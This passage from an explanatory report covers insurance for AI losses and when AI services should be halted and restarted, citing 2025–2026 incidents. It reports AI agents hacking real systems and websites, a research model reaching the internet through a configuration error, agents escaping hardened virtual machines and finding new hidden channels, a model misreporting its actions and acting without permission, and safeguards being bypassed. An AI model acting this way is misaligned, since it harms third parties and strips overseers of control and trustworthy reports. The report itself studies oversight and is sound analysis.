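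The $4 million loss would fall well within the limits of the largest specialised AI policies, which pay up to $50 million, but ordinary business policies may pay nothing. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, explains that ordinary policies used to cover many AI losses because they didn't mention AI. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add a standard clause that excludes injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI. Several large insurers have written their own exclusions, and state regulators have approved more than 80% of them, by Trout and colleagues' count.

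Cyber insurers have mostly clarified their wording instead of excluding AI, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). However, their policies are usually written for security breaches. If an agent causes damage with access that its owner deliberately gave it, there may be no hacker and no unauthorised login, and the insurer may dispute the claim.

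Insurers worry most about many claims arriving together. If an insurer's 1,000 business customers all use one model, and that model has a 10% chance each year of failing for all of them together, at a cost of $4 million each, the insurer must be able to pay $4 billion at once. Premiums that cover the average loss would take ten years to raise that sum.

Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI-related threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Several insurers advertise cover for false answers or for a model that gradually gets worse, but no product covers the combined losses when one model's failure hits many insured firms. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude failures of the underlying model for now. This is reasonable for an insurer that can't yet estimate the risk, but it leaves businesses without cover for abrupt changes in a model they share, which are the failures they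 are least able to prevent.

AI developers have a similar problem on a larger scale. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident might cost more than any single insurer, and possibly the whole industry, could cover, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Insurance had already not covered the full cost of the company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

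A company can also keep its own reserves, which aren't subject to an insurer's exclusions. Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), but has committed roughly $800 billion to computing. Trout and colleagues describe a catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage that could cost the economy several trillion if it set off a slowdown. Anthropic's cash could pay for the direct damage, if the company hadn't already spent it, but not for the wider economic losses. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) treats it as obvious that no commercial insurer can cover risks to humanity's existence.

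## When should an AI service be halted, and when restarted?

Unlike a rollback, halting a misbehaving AI system requires neither a diagnosis nor a working older version. But a halt also stops the system's useful work, and someone then has to decide when to restart it.

### What has stopped so far

| What stopped | Who stopped it, and why | How long | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's replies on X, July 2025 | xAI, after antisemitic posts | Days; exact restart time not disclosed | xAI removed the retired instructions |
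| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | The US government, after researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards | 19 days for Fable 5 | Government approval |
| Reinforcement learning on OpenAI's latest models, summer 2026 | OpenAI, after the Hugging Face attack and signs that its next model, Astra, was a dangerously good hacker | Two weeks, but the largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August | Stronger isolation and monitoring |
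| Anthropic's hacking tests and riskier training environments, summer 2026 | Anthropic, after Claude broke into real systems | "Briefly" for internal tests, several weeks for training; exact dates not disclosed | New safeguards, and manual review for some environments |
| Training of OpenAI's most capable models, September 2026 | OpenAI, after a research model reached the internet | Under a week from the announcement | Confidence in additional safeguards |
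| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI, after poor results in safety tests | Cancelled or delayed; accounts differ | None reported |

Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models* (2026) reported that the September training pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. Four weeks later, Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) gave a more specific trigger: a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access.

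OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due out in October. The model was less lazy than its predecessor, but it sometimes misreported what it had done and went ahead without asking permission, according to Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It ‘Regressed’ on Safety*. Ortutay (2026), in *A timeline of developments in AI safety*, calls the decision a delay. Either way, it was the least disruptive kind of halt, because no customer yet depended on the model.

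Only the Grok and Claude halts interrupted a service that customers were using, and the government ordered the Claude halt. The record therefore shows that AI companies will stop their own research, but provides much less evidence about whether they will cut off paying customers.

Stock exchanges announce the trigger, scope, length and reopening procedure of a halt in advance, but AI companies have mostly settled these after the trouble began. A market-wide halt also stops every trader at once, whereas an AI company that halts alone may fall behind its rivals. In August 2026 OpenAI was slowing down, while Anthropic said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed its planned safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that this could put the two companies on different release schedules just as both prepared to go public. About two weeks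 later, Anthropic revealed that it had paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026).

Promises made in advance are also less binding than a circuit breaker, which traders can't cancel, because a company can rewrite its own policy. Anthropic had committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their abilities outgrew its control over them, but it weakened that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

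### Should software or a person decide?

OpenAI has moved partway towards an automatic rule for pausing its own research. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitors that inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitors detecting worrying activity. If a critical security boundary has probably failed, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

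People still make the decision, but under this rule they must halt when in doubt. On 27 June, a security alert led OpenAI's staff to a message board that its agents were using, and the on-call team advised that the test did not need to stop. If the system had given that alert the highest priority, the new rule would have required the team to show that it was false.

Halting a service within an hour would often be fast enough. In July the agents found their cheat within four hours of opening the main message board, and Grok's bad replies continued for 16 hours. But 15 systems ran Claude's malicious package in about an hour, so halting it after an hour would have protected few of them.

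A simple calculation shows how sure staff should be before they halt a service while they investigate. They should do so if

*chance that the fault is real × harm per hour if it is > cost of halting per hour*

At full release, a fault in the online shop's assistant costs $100,000 an hour. If a halt costs $5,000 an hour in delayed refunds and extra staff, the shop should halt once the chance that the fault is real exceeds 5%. If other businesses depend on the assistant and a halt costs $60,000 an hour, the shop should wait until the chance exceeds 60%. But if the fault could also leak data worth $500,000 in an hour, that threshold falls to 10%.

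Automatic halts therefore suit actions that can be delayed with little harm but are hard to undo, such as payments. A person should usually decide whether to shut down a whole service that hospitals or shops rely on, and should have a deadline like OpenAI's so that discussion doesn't use up the time available.

### Should the threshold be public?

The June 2026 halt shows what can happen when nobody has agreed on a threshold for halting a service. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers had found a way to make the model identify software flaws that its safeguards should have stopped it from discussing. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. The government responded with export controls three days after the model's release.

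Anthropic then found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration. If so, the halt denied attackers little that they couldn't get from other models. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it also proposed a useful remedy, in which companies would score each way around a model's safeguards on four criteria: how much it adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs, and how easily others could find it. Governments and companies could then agree, before the next dispute, which scores justify a halt.

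A public threshold lets customers prepare and lets outsiders check whether a company has kept its word. Attackers who know the threshold can also stay just below it, or deliberately trigger it to shut the service down. A model might also learn to avoid triggering it. When Anthropic added its new monitor to training environments, it modified the design so that training would not encourage the model to evade the monitor.

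A company can reduce these risks by publishing which kinds of event will lead to a halt and who makes that decision, while keeping the details of its detection methods private.

### Would people rush to beat a halt?

The magnet effect could also occur with an AI service if people knew a halt was near and their rush to use the service brought the halt closer.

A cap on the shop's total refunds would meet both conditions. Customers who learned that refunds stop when the hour's total reaches $1.2 million would claim early in the hour and use up the cap sooner. A halt that depends on the share of bad answers is less vulnerable to such a rush, because ordinary requests don't raise that share.

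Staff could also hurry to start long training runs before a freeze. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's account of its summer halts describes a rush by staff or users, but there was little opportunity for one, because the order against Fable 5 took effect immediately and OpenAI stopped its riskiest research work straight after the Hugging Face incident. The case for a magnet effect here rests on an analogy with markets.

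A better-documented problem is that people dismiss warnings that should lead to a halt. Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed some automated warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, so the environments stayed in use for too long. The company doesn't explain why, but a reviewer who can hold up colleagues' work has a reason to prefer an innocent explanation, and that reason would be stronger if one warning could stop a whole service.

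### One feature or the whole service?

The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 applied only to foreign nationals. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. A company can halt part of a service only if it has already built a way to separate that part from the rest.

In July, OpenAI imposed a narrower halt, stopping models in its research clusters from running if they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. Fortune (2026) reported that work on customer products continued during OpenAI's later two-week training pause. In October 2026, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after finding that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. That removed the most dangerous connection but let the company continue tests that didn't need it.

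The online shop could likewise stop refunds while its assistant kept answering questions about deliveries. If engineers don't know the cause of a fault, they should first stop the actions they can't undo. They also need a safe point at which to interrupt each task, because an agent that stops halfway through moving customer records may leave some in both databases and others in neither.

A partial halt works only if it closes every route the harm could take. Switching off Grok's replies was enough because the harm came through them. But when OpenAI replaced the system that its agents had used to exchange messages in early July, the agents soon found another. When a fault could spread by several routes, it is safer to stop everything and restart the parts one at a time.

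### What does a halt cost?

Fable 5's users lost access for 19 days, although Anthropic's older models remained available. The halt also cut off Mythos 5, which was available only to selected organisations that used it to defend software against attack. None of them regained access for two weeks. The government approved access for a group of American organisations on 26 June, and others waited longer.

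Disruption to users can continue after the restart. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. The older Opus 4.8 answers any requests the classifier blocks.

The main burdens for a developer are delays and computing costs. OpenAI reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its new security requirements, and estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Experts told Fortune that the computing for the Hugging Face investigation alone probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

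When a public service stops, customers either wait or go elsewhere. Suppose a service normally receives 100,000 requests an hour and can handle up to 120,000. If it stops for two hours and everyone waits, it will restart with a backlog of 200,000 requests. It can clear only 20,000 of these an hour on top of its normal traffic, so the backlog will last ten hours. If half of the customers switch to rivals during the halt, the backlog will last five hours, but the rivals will have to handle an extra 50,000 requests an hour.

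A company can limit the damage from a halt by keeping an older model ready and telling customers which tasks will stop first. This makes it easier to justify halting on weaker evidence.

### When is it safe to restart?

US stock exchanges usually reopen 15 minutes after the first market-wide halt, whether or not the bad news has changed. This can work because the pause itself may bring back buyers. Pausing a faulty AI model does not fix it, so restarting it should depend on evidence that the fault is gone.

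OpenAI and Anthropic both restarted in stages last summer. OpenAI first restored a limited, more secure way for its models to run code. It then decided separately whether each kind of work could resume, moved safety research to the new environments first, and ran smaller training jobs before its largest one. Anthropic resumed most of its reinforcement learning but kept some environments closed until a person had reviewed them and others until an improved classifier was ready.

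OpenAI similarly brought back the long-running model it had paused during internal use, limiting it to a small group under deliberately strict controls. It then adjusted the controls to reduce unnecessary interruptions. IT Brief New Zealand reported that OpenAI had not seen the model get around the safeguards in any serious way in the several weeks since. Starting with strict controls is sensible because having to loosen an unnecessary one later does less harm than finding out that a loose one has failed.

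Engineers should keep some tests out of the repair work and use them only to decide whether to restart the service. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford, quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed does not necessarily fix the underlying problem.

They also need enough tests. If a fault affected one task in 1,000 before the halt, 3,000 new tasks without a failure would give 95% confidence that the rate had fallen below that level. Showing that it had fallen to a tenth of that level would take 30,000 tasks without a failure. If the fault arose among groups of agents, the tests must use groups. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, told the Science Media Centre that testing agents one at a time can't always predict how they will behave together, because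 the size of the group can change the outcome.

Before ending its September pause, OpenAI ran a more demanding test in which teams of its own agents tried to break out of the new training environments. According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, the agents escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet and communicated between tasks that OpenAI had meant to isolate. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. A week without incidents would have been much weaker evidence that the environments were secure, because the agents might not have tried to escape.

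The weak point was the lack of outside verification. OpenAI had promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", which nobody outside the company could check, and the public learned of the restart 22 days later. Reuters also reported that, in a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research had found several flaws in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. Barez argued that release decisions need independent oversight, and the same applies to restarts. An outside evaluator could at least confirm whether the company had met its own conditions.

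### Can reporting deadlines help?

Laws and codes now require some developers to tell the authorities about serious incidents. The table shows the reporting deadlines in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as published in July 2025, and in California's law SB 53, as signed that September.

| Rule | Incident | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
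| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU code | Death | 10 days |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| California | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| California | Other critical safety incidents | 15 days |

Even the shortest of these periods is too long for a report to stop an incident that spreads within hours. The periods also begin only when the company learns of the incident. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face locked out the last agents, so even a report filed that afternoon would not have shortened the attack.

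Many delays have been far longer than any deadline in the table. An OpenAI agent entered an Australian government health statistics portal on 18 June 2026, but the public did not hear about it until Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it on 24 September and complained that the company had taken too long. Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, and Ortutay notes that Google did so after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*.

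Some incidents also fall outside the definitions. California's law mainly covers death, injury and catastrophic risk, so it may not apply to a break-in that only exposes data. OpenAI signed the EU code, but when its agents filled a German wiki, the incident fitted neither the code's category for security breaches nor the one for serious harm, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. OpenAI promised to set its own standards for reporting such behaviour.

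Companies can still use each other's reports to decide what to halt. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, which prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Within three days Anthropic had found break-ins dating back to April, and it then paused the tests that caused them. Six days after Anthropic published its findings, Meta disclosed that one of its models had also hacked a company. The testing firm Irregular, which ran Meta's test, attributed this to the same test-environment problem Anthropic had reported. Irregular had also run the Google tests in May. If any of these companies had noticed and reported the problem that spring, the others could have stopped their tests months earlier.
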